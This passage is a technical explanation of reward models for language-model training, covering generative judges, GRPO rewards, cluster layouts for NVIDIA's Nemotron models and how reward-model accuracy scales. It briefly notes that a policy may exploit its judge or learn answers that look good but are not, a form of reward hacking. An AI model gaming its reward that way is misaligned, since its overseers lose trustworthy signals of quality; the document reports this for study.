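Suppose the dataset gives the two answers about eggs scores of 4 and 1 and a ranking of 1. The judgement above, which gave scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, is off by one in two places and gets a reward of −2. If the eight judgements of this pair get rewards of 0, −2, −2, −2, −3, −3, −6 and −6, the average is −3 and the standard deviation is 1.94. GRPO gives the best judgement an advantage of 1.55, those with a reward of −2 an advantage of 0.52, and the two worst an advantage of −1.55. The advantage applies to every token in the judgement, so the reasoning becomes more or less likely along with the verdict.

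Many groups use a simpler reward of 1 for naming the right answer and 0 for naming the wrong one. A judge that guesses at random would earn a 1 half the time. NVIDIA's formula scores three numbers from the judge by how far off each one is, so a lucky guess is less likely to earn the full reward.

The training data combined human comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, part of a collection of 140,000 votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, and synthetic examples about safety. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 labelled comparisons, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, so the judge learned from fewer than 200,000 human comparisons, whereas WorldPM used 15 million. Most of the extra computation in training such a judge goes into writing judgements rather than reading more data.

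Language models that compare two answers often favour one position, such as the first. NVIDIA therefore included every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. During training, accuracy rose steadily on two public tests and on NVIDIA's own validation set.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

None of these rewards depends on the reasoning, so if a judgement reaches the right verdict through a false criticism, training will make that criticism more likely too.

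*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often reach the correct verdict but give a flawed criticism. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare criticisms from several judges with the human-written ones in HelpSteer3. The criticism was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts and in 44% of those from a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. Correct answers to mathematics problems almost never came with invalid reasoning, presumably because it is much harder to reach the right answer to a calculation by chance than to pick the right one of two verdicts. The measurement is imperfect, since a judge could notice a real flaw that the human critic missed.

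Training on verdicts alone can make the reasoning worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes a list of criteria, decides which answer does better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning on the overall verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on the separate criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge probably chose a winner based on other cues and filled in the criteria to match.

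Both groups got better results by rewarding the reasoning directly. Chen and colleagues trained a second model to compare the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the overall verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. With this reward and guidance from model-written lists of criteria, the judge reached 76.7% accuracy overall and 65.8% on the separate criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts more highly when the judge's criticism resembled a human one, and their 7-billion-parameter judge gained about three points on average over seven tests. The written reasons are therefore useful for training, but they don't reliably explain why the judge preferred an answer.

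### A judge with 550 billion parameters

NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) records that the judge for the company's next language model, Nemotron 3 Super, used the same Qwen base. For the largest model in the family, NVIDIA switched to a base of its own. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a policy with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active for each token, and a judge of the same size. NVIDIA built the judge from an early version of Ultra that had been through supervised fine-tuning, so the judge and the policy derive from the same earlier model. NVIDIA wanted to make the judge harder for the policy to exploit.

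The judge still outputs two helpfulness scores and a ranking, but it now also accepts written principles. If the input contains several principles, the judge gives two scores and a ranking for each, then two overall scores and an overall ranking. Only the overall scores are used as the reward when training the policy. If the input contains no principles, the judge evaluates general helpfulness.

The model card from NVIDIA (2026) illustrates this with a question about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer explains that the chatbot has no access to current data. The other gives a typical temperature range and mentions that evenings are cooler near the coast. The principle in the example is that an answer should admit the lack of real-time data, so the first answer should win, even though many people would find the second more useful.

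NVIDIA trained the policy in several rounds. After each one, staff looked for weaknesses in its answers and collected new training data to address them. With a scalar model, a change in what counts as a good answer would normally require collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. With this judge, NVIDIA could write a new principle without retraining. This flexibility makes the judge harder to trust, because it may misread a principle or apply it too literally.

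### Generating and training in the same run

Training a scalar model on comparisons needs only one kind of program. The answers already exist, so the network can process all of an answer's tokens at once. A judge trained by reinforcement learning must first write its judgements one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Training libraries are poorly suited to writing judgements, partly because they set aside memory for gradients and optimiser states, which are only needed for training. Generation engines, such as the widely used open-source program vLLM, keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory so that the network doesn't reprocess the whole text at every step. They also start a new text as soon as another finishes.

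In a reinforcement learning run, the inference engine generates a batch of judgements, a program scores them, the training library updates the weights, and the new weights go back to the engine. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano this way on tasks with verifiable rewards, using Megatron-Core to update the weights, vLLM to generate text and NeMo RL to coordinate the two. The engine and the training library can give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they carry out the arithmetic differently, and NVIDIA had to correct for the mismatch. A generative judge has an ordinary output layer and trains like any other language model, so the restriction that keeps Bradley-Terry reward models off Megatron-Core in NeMo RL does not apply to it.

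Writing the judgements takes up most of the training time. Wang, Wang and colleagues timed a training step for a 7-billion-parameter judge at 156 seconds, of which writing the judgements took 95 and updating the weights took 36. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, writing took 376 of 655 seconds. Comparing the verdicts with the labels took two seconds in both cases.

Memory needs also grow. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 235-billion-parameter judge takes 3,760 GB, which would fill 47 GPUs of 80 GB each before counting activations. If the generation engine runs on separate GPUs, it needs at least another 470 GB for its own copy of the weights.

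### More computation for each judgement

A generative judge can use extra computation on a comparison by writing longer reasoning or by judging the pair several times. Repeated judgements differ because the engine picks each token at random according to its probability. A program can take a majority vote on the winner or average the scores. Averaging keeps more information than voting. Helpfulness scores of 4, 4 and 5 average 4.33, which can separate two answers that would tie at 4 in a single judgement.

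*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) made this approach well known. Its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is a 27-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 2. For each prompt, the judge writes its own principles, critiques the answers against them and scores the answers. Repeated samples produce different principles, so combining the judgements by vote covers more aspects of an answer than a single judgement would. A second model, the meta reward model, rates the judgements so that weak ones can be dropped before the vote. Sampling more judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge improved results more than switching to larger models, up to 671 billion parameters.

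More recent figures show smaller but fairly consistent gains. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, tested judges that work through a list of criteria in writing, on eight groups of test questions:

| Size of judge | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| 8 billion parameters | 65.0 | 68.1 |

Five votes from the smaller judge beat one vote from the larger, which is consistent with the DeepSeek-GRM result. Voting with the smaller judge saves memory, but five judgements from a 4-billion-parameter model take about two and a half times as much computation to write as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. For the larger judge, more than half of the average gain came from the questions on following precise instructions, where the score rose from 31.9 to 45.0. The other seven groups of questions gained 1.7 points on average.

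Votes would help far more if their errors were independent. A judge with a 65% chance of being right on every pair would be right 76% of the time by majority of five votes. In practice the votes come from one network and share its systematic errors. Voting removes the errors from random sampling, but if the judge usually gets a pair wrong, voting makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured how voting affects the policy instead. In one setting, eight votes per comparison from a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, from 36.4% to 37.8%. Further votes brought smaller and smaller improvements. In some other settings, with an 8-billion-parameter judge, voting slightly lowered the policy's results.

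The evidence for longer reasoning is harder to interpret. NVIDIA's sample code for the 550-billion-parameter judge allows up to 24,576 tokens per judgement, or dozens of pages. But Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge that replaces written reasoning with a series of internal vectors. It used about 75 steps per judgement instead of about 660, and with five votes it scored 69.0, against 68.1 for the written version. Much of the written text was evidently unnecessary for reaching the verdict, at least on these tests. People cannot read the vectors directly, although a separate model could quite accurately turn vectors made from existing written judgements back into text.

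### Which type gains more from size

The broadest comparison comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who ran scalar models, trained judges and untrained language models on the same seven tests. These are the average scores:

| | 7–8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar models | 65.7–68.7 | not tested | 71.8 |
| Judges trained on verdicts | 57.6–59.0 | 70.1–70.4 | not tested |
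| Judge trained on verdicts and criticisms | 64.8 | 73.0 | not tested |
| Untrained base of the judges | 52.1 | 66.7 | not tested |

Scalar models scored higher at the smallest size but gained only about three points from roughly nine times as many parameters. The generative judges gained between 8 and 13 points from four and a half times as many. The researchers conclude that generative reward models scale better with size.

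In the last row of the table, however, the untrained base model gained 14.6 points between the two sizes, more than any of the trained judges. Training added 12.7 points to the best judge at 7 billion parameters and only 6.3 at 32 billion. So the steep improvement came from the base model, which was a very poor judge at the smaller size. The scalar models came from other groups, with different base models and data, and only one represents the 70-billion-parameter class. The result is good evidence that small reasoning judges are weak, but much weaker evidence that scalar models stop improving.

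Strong models without special training as judges also did well. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 74.6, higher than every trained reward model in the comparison. Special training seems to matter more when the preferences are unusual. Li and colleagues tested models on 500 pairs of stories that screenwriters had judged. Their trained 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with the screenwriters 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training.

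The same test compares the two types at equal sizes. At 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the generative judges scored 64.5%, 66.7% and 68.3%, while the scalar models scored 51.8%, 53.2% and 54.1%, barely better than guessing. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the improvement with size is uncertain for both types, but the gap of 13 or 14 points between them is far too large to be chance. Part of the generative judges' lead may come from also having learned from Gemini's written analyses, which a scalar model cannot use in ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

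Two scalar models clearly outscored a judge model on RewardBench, a standard test of chat, safety and reasoning. Chen and colleagues list 93.8% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters, and 87.2% for their own 8-billion-parameter judge. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 90.4%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. On RM-Bench, which pairs good answers with subtly wrong ones and varies their style, the judge scored 75.7% and the larger scalar model 67.3%.

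Most of the judge's lead on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, but the scalar model was almost 13 points ahead on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, so these results don't show that written reasoning always helps with technical answers. A plausible explanation is that scalar models rely more on style, which often points to the better answer in RewardBench but is deliberately misleading in RM-Bench.

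Of two NVIDIA models built to follow written principles, the generative one also scores higher. NVIDIA (2025) reports that this 32-billion-parameter model scores 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers. The 70-billion-parameter scalar version scored 83.6% and 76.3%, according to Featherless AI's *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward Principle* (2025). These two also start from different language models. On fixed tests, generative judges of about 30 billion parameters look better at catching subtle errors, while scalar models remain the stronger choice at small sizes and for more obvious differences in quality. These tests do not measure whether the better judge also trains a better policy.

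### The cost in tokens and delay

If two answers have 500 tokens each, including their share of the prompt, a scalar model processes 1,000 tokens to score them. A judge processes the same 1,000 tokens and then generates about 660 more, if it is like the 8-billion-parameter one that Yuan and colleagues timed. For networks of equal size, the judge therefore needs about 1.7 times as much arithmetic. Generating five judgements and taking a vote raises this to 4.3 times, provided the engine processes the input only once. A single judgement of 10,000 tokens raises it to 11 times.

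The delay grows much more. The scalar model needs one pass through the network for each answer and can process both answers at the same time. The judge needs 660 passes one after another, and each pass rereads the network's active weights from memory. Generation engines make up for some of this by writing many judgements in parallel, which increases the number finished per second but doesn't make any single judgement finish sooner.

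Comparing answers in pairs can also require many more runs. A scalar model scores 16 answers to a prompt in 16 runs, but comparing every pair would take 120. NVIDIA reduced this to 16 by arranging the answers in a circle and comparing each only with its two neighbours. Every answer appears first in one comparison and second in the other, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If the scores within a pair are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. However, an answer's reward may depend somewhat on which neighbours it gets.

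With 128 prompts per update, the circle still requires 2,048 judgements. The 8-billion-parameter judge, running on eight GPUs, produced about 6.6 judgements per second on one of the tests. At that speed, computing the rewards for a single policy update would take about five minutes. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano uses almost three times as many parameters per token.

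## Running a large reward model while the policy trains

Five minutes of scoring for every policy update would matter less if the rest of the cluster could do useful work in the meantime. Whether it can depends on which GPUs run the reward model and how the training program orders the work.

### One step through the cluster

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a step of PPO into three stages. First, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. Second, the reward model scores the finished answers, a frozen reference copy of the policy computes their probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value function predicts the reward at each token. Third, the policy and the value function train on the results, and the updated policy answers the next batch of prompts.

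The cluster has to hold all four networks. If each has 70 billion parameters, they need the following memory before activations:

| Network | Work in each step | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes answers, then trains | 1,120 GB |
| Value function | predicts rewards, then trains | 1,120 GB |
| Reference copy | computes probabilities | 140 GB |
| Scalar reward model | computes scores | 140 GB |

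The total is 2,520 GB, which requires at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB each. The reward model takes up little of this because its weights are fixed, so it needs two bytes per parameter instead of 16. GRPO has no value function, which saves 1,120 GB, and a run without the KL penalty doesn't need the reference copy. A generative judge needs extra memory to store intermediate results while it writes its judgements.

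### Why the stages need different layouts

Training processes all the tokens of an answer at once, so arithmetic limits its speed. It also needs a lot of memory, so engineers split the policy across many GPUs. When the policy generates answers, each pass through the network produces only one token per answer, and the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights from memory. Splitting the policy across many GPUs then leaves much of their computing power unused.

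An engineer with eight GPUs might, for example, split a 7-billion-parameter policy across all eight for training but run four copies for generation, each split across two GPUs. In tests on 16 GPUs, Sheng and colleagues found that, compared with an eight-way split, a two-way split cut the generation time of a 7-billion-parameter policy by 60.3%, and a four-way split cut that of a 13-billion-parameter policy by 36.4%. Splitting the policy across fewer GPUs than this brought no further improvement, because each GPU then had to store more intermediate results.

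Scoring with a scalar reward model resembles the forward pass in training. A generative judge spends most of its running time producing tokens, so it needs the same kind of layout as the policy does during generation. A team that replaces its scalar model with a judge therefore has to change the layout.

Switching the policy between its training and generation layouts means moving its weights, which take up 140 GB for 70 billion parameters. In one earlier system that trained and generated on different GPUs, this transfer took up to 36.4% of the step time. HybridFlow uses the same GPUs for both and arranges the two layouts so that each GPU keeps the weights it already holds and fetches only the missing ones. This shortened the switch by 11.7 seconds on average and by up to 78.2 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter policy. ReaL, another 2024 research system, also reallocates the other networks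 in the run. A reward model with its own GPUs avoids this problem because its weights load once and stay in place.

### Sharing GPUs or separating them

The simplest placement, which Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat library used, puts all the networks on the same GPUs and runs the networks in turn. Every stage uses all the GPUs, but the networks must fit in memory together, and splitting a small batch across a large cluster gives each GPU too little work to use it fully.

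OpenRLHF, in the version that Sheng and colleagues tested, gave each network its own GPUs, so the reward model, reference copy and value function could run at the same time. But the reward model's GPUs sat idle while the policy generated answers and trained. NeMo-Aligner put the policy and the reference copy on one group of GPUs and the value function and the reward model on another.

HybridFlow estimates how long a step would take under each of the 15 ways to group the four networks and picks the fastest. With networks of equal size, sharing all the GPUs was best on clusters of 16 to 64 GPUs, and separating the networks became faster at 96. For 13-billion-parameter networks on 128 GPUs, the fastest plan gave 64 to the policy, 32 to the value function, and 16 each to the reference copy and the reward model.

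Sheng and colleagues also paired a 13-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and value function of 70 billion parameters each. On up to 64 GPUs, sharing GPUs was 44.8% faster on average than the other placements. On 128 GPUs, the best plan put the value function on one half of the cluster and everything else, including the reward model, on the other, so the two large networks could process the same answers at the same time. The policy and its reference copy were small, so without the reward model their half of the GPUs would have sat idle during scoring.

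Across its PPO tests, HybridFlow processed on average 3.67 times as many tokens per second as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.25 times as many as OpenRLHF and 12.52 times as many as NeMo-Aligner. These figures are mostly of historical interest. NeMo-Aligner's generation code didn't cache intermediate results for earlier tokens, so generation took up to 81.2% of its step time, and better placement explains only part of its gap with HybridFlow. The tests also fixed every answer at exactly 1,024 tokens, which was fair to the older systems but excluded the very long answers that slow current runs.

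Later systems let the team choose a placement or change it during the run. G-Core (2025) adjusts the division of GPUs as the workload changes. In RedAI Infra's *generative reward model* documentation, the judge has its own entry in the list of GPU assignments and can either have separate GPUs or share them. If it shares GPUs, the team has to limit how much memory each generation engine reserves. NeMo RL runs a trained scalar reward model as what NVIDIA calls an environment, a program that returns rewards to the training loop, and gives it its own GPU settings.

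### The cluster for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA's guide to training Nemotron 3 Ultra assumes GB200 nodes, which are servers with four GPUs each. In the main reinforcement learning stage, 64 nodes train the policy, 172 generate answers and 20 run the environments. Most rewards in this stage come from checks such as unit tests, but some come from judge models, which run on the environment nodes by default.

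A later stage trains a version of the policy on chat, using only the 550-billion-parameter judge's comparisons as the reward. NVIDIA then uses this version as one of several teachers for the final model. The table gives the number of GPUs in each stage, along with an optional layout for the main stage that moves two judges into a separate pool:

| | Main stage | Main stage, separate judges | Chat stage |
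|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Writing answers | 688 | 688 | 112 |
| Environments | 80 | 16 | 80 |
| Separate 550-billion-parameter judge | – | 64 | – |
| Separate general-purpose judge | – | 16 | – |
| Total | 1,024 | 1,040 | 320 |

In the main stage, 2.7 times as many GPUs generate answers as train the policy. Judging and other environment work use only 8% of the cluster in that stage, but 25% in the chat stage, where every reward requires the large judge. An earlier version of NVIDIA's guide gave the chat stage four environment nodes, all occupied by four copies of the judge. The revised version allocates five times as many GPUs to this work. The earlier version also warns that it is a runnable reference and doesn't reproduce the full training programme, so the layouts may differ from those in NVIDIA's own runs.

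The separate pool protects the training run from some judge failures. By default, the judges share a Ray cluster with the training processes (Ray is a program that coordinates work across many servers), so a judge that runs out of memory or restarts can disrupt everything else. In the separate pool, each copy of the judge has its own small Ray cluster, and a load balancer distributes requests among the copies. The team can also add judges without changing the rest of the layout.

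Even with this isolation, the policy can't train without rewards. If a required judge service exits, the launcher stops the whole job, and the team has to resume from the last saved checkpoint. NVIDIA attributes 56% of the software failures in its reinforcement learning runs to generation engines that crashed or timed out, though that figure doesn't distinguish the policy's engines from the judges'. Restarting also used to be slow. On about 1,000 GPUs, compiling code and loading the models from a cold start took 38.8 minutes, which NVIDIA cut to 0.4 minutes by saving the compiled code.

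### Fitting the judge on four GPUs

In the separate pool, each of the 16 copies of the judge runs on four GPUs. At 16 bits per parameter, the judge's weights take up 1,100 GB. Split across four GPUs, that would be 275 GB each, but a GB200 GPU has only about 186 GB of memory. NVIDIA's model card for the judge therefore lists eight GB200 GPUs as the minimum.

The four-GPU copies must therefore use fewer bits per weight. The guide doesn't give their precision, but NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit number format, is plausible. The policy has the same architecture and size as the judge, and vLLM (2026) lists eight GB200 GPUs for the policy's 16-bit version and four for its NVFP4 version. Eight-bit weights would take 550 GB and would also fit, but with less room for the judgements in progress.

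Compression could make the judge less accurate. In NVIDIA's report, the four-bit policy scored 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than the 16-bit one on four of five agent tests and 1.2 points higher on the fifth. A judge's accuracy might change by a different amount, since it often has to distinguish between answers of nearly equal quality.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, a guide to training a policy with 30 billion parameters, runs the same judge on eight GPUs per copy, which is enough for 16-bit weights. It uses 64 GPUs for eight copies, while the Ultra guide fits 16 copies on the same number by giving each copy four GPUs, and therefore less computing power and memory bandwidth.

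### From comparisons to one reward per answer

In Ultra's chat stage, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, as it did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Comparing every pair would take 15,360 judgements per update, against 2,048 with the ring of neighbours that NVIDIA used for Nano. With $n$ answers, the number of pairs is $n(n-1)/2$, so doubling the answers roughly quadruples the work, whereas in a ring it only doubles:

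| Answers per prompt | Judgements with every pair | Judgements in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,584 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 15,360 | 2,048 |
| 32 | 63,488 | 4,096 |

In Nano's ring, an answer's reward starts as the average of its helpfulness scores from the comparisons with its two neighbours:

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_i^{\text{previous}} + s_i^{\text{next}}\big).$$

To break a tie, the program uses the judge's ranking $r$, adding $3.5 - r$ to the score of the answer shown first and subtracting it from the other score. Suppose an answer scores 4 against its previous neighbour, which scores 3, and then ties at 4 with the next one. If the judge ranks it slightly better in the tie ($r = 3$), its score in that comparison becomes 4.5 and its neighbour's becomes 3.5. The answer's reward is the average of 4 and 4.5, or 4.25.

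The tie-break can produce a large gap in reward when the judge's ratings contradict each other. If the judge gives both answers a 4 but ranks the first as much better ($r = 1$), their scores become 6.5 and 1.5. This five-point gap is larger than any the helpfulness scores could produce by themselves.

NVIDIA also adjusted the rewards for length. The judge saw only the final answers, but during training the policy wrote longer and longer reasoning before them, which slowed generation. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for short reasoning. Among the 16 responses to a prompt, the one with the shortest reasoning received half a point more than the one with the longest. Short answers earned a bonus in the same way. The bonuses summed to zero within each group, so a prompt that needed long answers carried no penalty overall. The shortest response received a further half point if its reward was high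 enough within the group. The policy's output became about 30% shorter during training with no loss of accuracy.

The ring needs fewer comparisons but produces noisier rewards. Comparing every pair would give each answer 15 scores instead of two. If the errors were independent, averaging 15 scores would reduce the random error to about a third of what it is with two. The real benefit would be smaller because, as with repeated votes, the errors aren't independent. GRPO also averages over 128 prompts in each update, which reduces the effect of random errors in individual rewards.

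Another option is a judge that scores each answer separately. *IRPM* (2026) argues for such judges, partly because they need less compute. Separate scoring takes 2,048 judgements per update, the same number as the ring, but each input contains one answer instead of two. However, the judge can't compare answers directly and has to apply the same standard across thousands of separate judgements. Judges that rank the whole group at once also avoid comparing every pair, but an answer's score can then change with the other answers in the group.

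### Waiting for slow judgements

NVIDIA's *llm as judge* explains that in NeMo Gym, the company's library for running environments, a verification program can call the judge once a rollout has ended. The judge can therefore score early rollouts while the policy is still generating the rest of the batch.

Comparing answers limits this overlap. In a ring, each comparison can start only after both neighbouring answers are finished, so one very long answer delays two comparisons. GRPO also needs the group's average reward, so the other 15 answers can't contribute to the update until the long answer has its reward.

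More copies of the judge shorten the queue. With the ring, each copy has 128 judgements to generate per update if there are 16 copies, and 512 if there are four. But extra copies don't speed up a single long judgement, so past a certain number of copies, only shorter judgements or faster generation will help. At 50 tokens per second, a judgement that used all 24,576 tokens allowed in NVIDIA's sample code would take about eight minutes.

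A judgement can also fail. NVIDIA's software sets aside failed calls, such as timeouts, so that they can run again later, but it counts a reply without a readable verdict as a wrong answer. This rule is reasonable for a test with known answers, but in preference training it could punish a good answer because the judge ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

The training program can hide part of the delay by overlapping the stages. Let $T_g$, $T_s$ and $T_u$ be the times for generating answers, scoring them and updating the policy, with separate GPUs for generation and training. If each stage waits for the previous one, a step takes

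$$T_{\text{sync}} = T_g + T_s + T_u.$$

In asynchronous training, the policy trains on one batch while the generation GPUs and judges prepare the next, so a step takes only as long as the slower side:

$$T_{\text{async}} = \max(T_g + T_s,\; T_u).$$

Suppose generation takes 300 seconds, scoring 100 and the update 200. The step takes 600 seconds if the stages run one after another and 400 if the update runs alongside generation and scoring. A reward model that takes twice as long adds 100 seconds in both cases. If generation took only 50 seconds, generation and the slower scoring would together take 250 seconds, so the overlapped step would grow by 50 seconds, from 200 to 250.

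NVIDIA trained Ultra this way, with generation one step ahead of the update. Generation was usually slower than the update, mainly because a few answers were much longer than the rest. NVIDIA sped it up with speculative decoding, in which a small extra part of the network predicts several tokens and the full network checks them in one pass. With five predicted tokens, generation ran 1.46 times as fast, and the longest answers benefited most. The judge has the same architecture, so the technique could speed up its judgements as well.

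The drawback of asynchronous training is that the answers come from a slightly older policy than the one being updated. The usual correction weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the older policy generated it. The rewards don't need this correction, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on which version of the policy generated it.

### How the reward model's size affects the step

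A rough calculation shows when a larger judge uses most of the compute. Assume that each rollout has 2,000 tokens, that reading or writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and that training on a token takes six. The policy then needs 16,000 operations per active parameter for each rollout. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000, each judgement takes 6,000 operations per active parameter of the judge.

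Ultra and its judge both use 55 billion parameters per token, so these figures are directly comparable. Comparing rollouts in a ring takes one judgement per rollout and adds about 38% to the policy's computation. Comparing every pair would take 7.5 judgements per rollout and almost three times as much computation as the policy.

Judging takes a larger share of the computation when a small policy trains against the same judge. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses 3 billion parameters per token, so under the same assumptions, even a ring would need about seven times as much computation for judging as for the policy. Yet in NVIDIA's layout for Lightning, the judge has 64 GPUs, while 256 train the policy and write its answers. The main reason is probably that many of the tasks have verifiable rewards and never reach this judge. Lightning's rollouts can also reach 73,728 tokens including the prompt, which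 raises the policy's share of the work.

A team can also spread the cost of a large judge over several runs. In the Ultra guide's setup, a training job can send its comparisons to a judge service outside the job, which NVIDIA suggests sharing among many jobs. Since the judge's weights stay fixed, the same copies can score answers for one policy while another is training. Sharing works best when the runs need scores at different times, because each run waits longer if several batches arrive together.

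## How accuracy changes with model size and number of comparisons

A larger reward model adds compute to every policy update, so a team needs to know how much the extra parameters improve accuracy. Developers of language models answer this kind of question with scaling laws. They train several small networks, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a larger one will perform. For reward models, this works for only some types of comparison, and on at least one test more training made the largest network worse.

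### What a scaling law predicts

A power law relates the loss $L$ to a quantity $X$, such as the number of parameters or training examples:

$$L(X) = L_\infty + \beta X^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the loss falls, $\beta$ sets the overall level, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that remains however large $X$ becomes. If the floor is zero, each doubling of $X$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$. For language models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kaplan and colleagues found exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data in 2020. Doubling the parameters then cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%.

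A reward model's loss can't fall to zero, because people disagree about which answer is better. If each label has a 16% chance of going against the majority, a network that predicts these odds exactly still has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.44. One that always rates both answers equally has a loss of 0.69, so even a perfect model improves on guessing by only 0.25.

Researchers use three measures of reward model quality, which often give different results. The loss on held-out comparisons is the easiest to fit a curve to. These comparisons come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. Static accuracy is only how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. If the preferred answer's lead over the other answer grows from 0.1 to 1.0, the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.31, but accuracy stays the same. If the network ranks the pair wrongly, widening the gap between the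 scores from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. The loss can therefore rise as a network grows more confident, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

The third measure is performance on types of test the network wasn't trained for. This matters most for reinforcement learning, because the policy will produce answers unlike those in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as held-out accuracy.

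### The public tests and their top scores

In *RewardBench*, the worse answer in each pair often has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor on which models score about 20 points lower. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). PPE combines votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with questions whose answers a program can check.

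The original RewardBench has little room left for improvement. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* announced first place for a 70-billion-parameter model with 94.1%. That model was one-fifth the size of the company's earlier 340-billion-parameter one. *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces a generative judge, compares recent models on two of the harder tests:

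| Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (scalar) | 70 billion | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 (scalar) | 8 billion | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 (scalar) | 8 billion | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Skill-RM (generative) | 27 billion | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| Skill-RM (generative) | 122 billion, 10 billion active | 82.9 | 84.2 |

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared models on PPE. The best was the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which agreed with 70.6% of the human votes and scored 75.1% on the checkable questions.

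The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in data, method and starting network. Those other differences can outweigh a ninefold difference in size. The two Skywork models have the same number of parameters, but their scores differ by six points on one test and ten on the other, apparently only because they started from different networks. Measuring the effect of size requires networks from one family, trained on the same comparisons.

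### Early results

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Either doubling requires about twice as much training computation, so at that scale, increasing model size was the better use of additional computation.

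Human comparisons were scarce, so Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first trained reward models on votes from public forums and then fine-tuned them on human comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that this helped the models learn more from small sets of human comparisons, but that the experiments used only about 5,000 of them and tested on data from the same source. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters on conversations with a chatbot. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and the amount of data, though the trend was less regular for some mixtures of data.

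### Fifteen million forum votes

WorldPM extended the forum idea to about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. Wang and colleagues paired answers to the same question that had different vote totals. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed constant, so an intermediate checkpoint resembles a finished run on less data. A single run therefore shows how performance changes with the number of comparisons.

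They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets unlike the training data. As the number of comparisons grew, the loss changed as follows:

| Type of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: well-written answers with errors, or that miss the question | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective: code, mathematics, knowledge, precise instructions | no improvement on any test | falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | falls on all |
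| Subjective: preferences of the public, trained annotators or GPT-4 | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

The adversarial result is the most encouraging. More data steadily improved the reward model's ability to spot answers that look good but aren't, which a policy tends to find during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models' known tendency to overrate such answers may come from too little training data.

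The paper describes the objective result as emergent, meaning that the ability appears only in larger networks. The experiment tested only three sizes, so it can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or builds up gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters. More training raised the 7-billion-parameter network's loss on hard science questions, perhaps because the network learned what an expert answer looks like without being able to check one.

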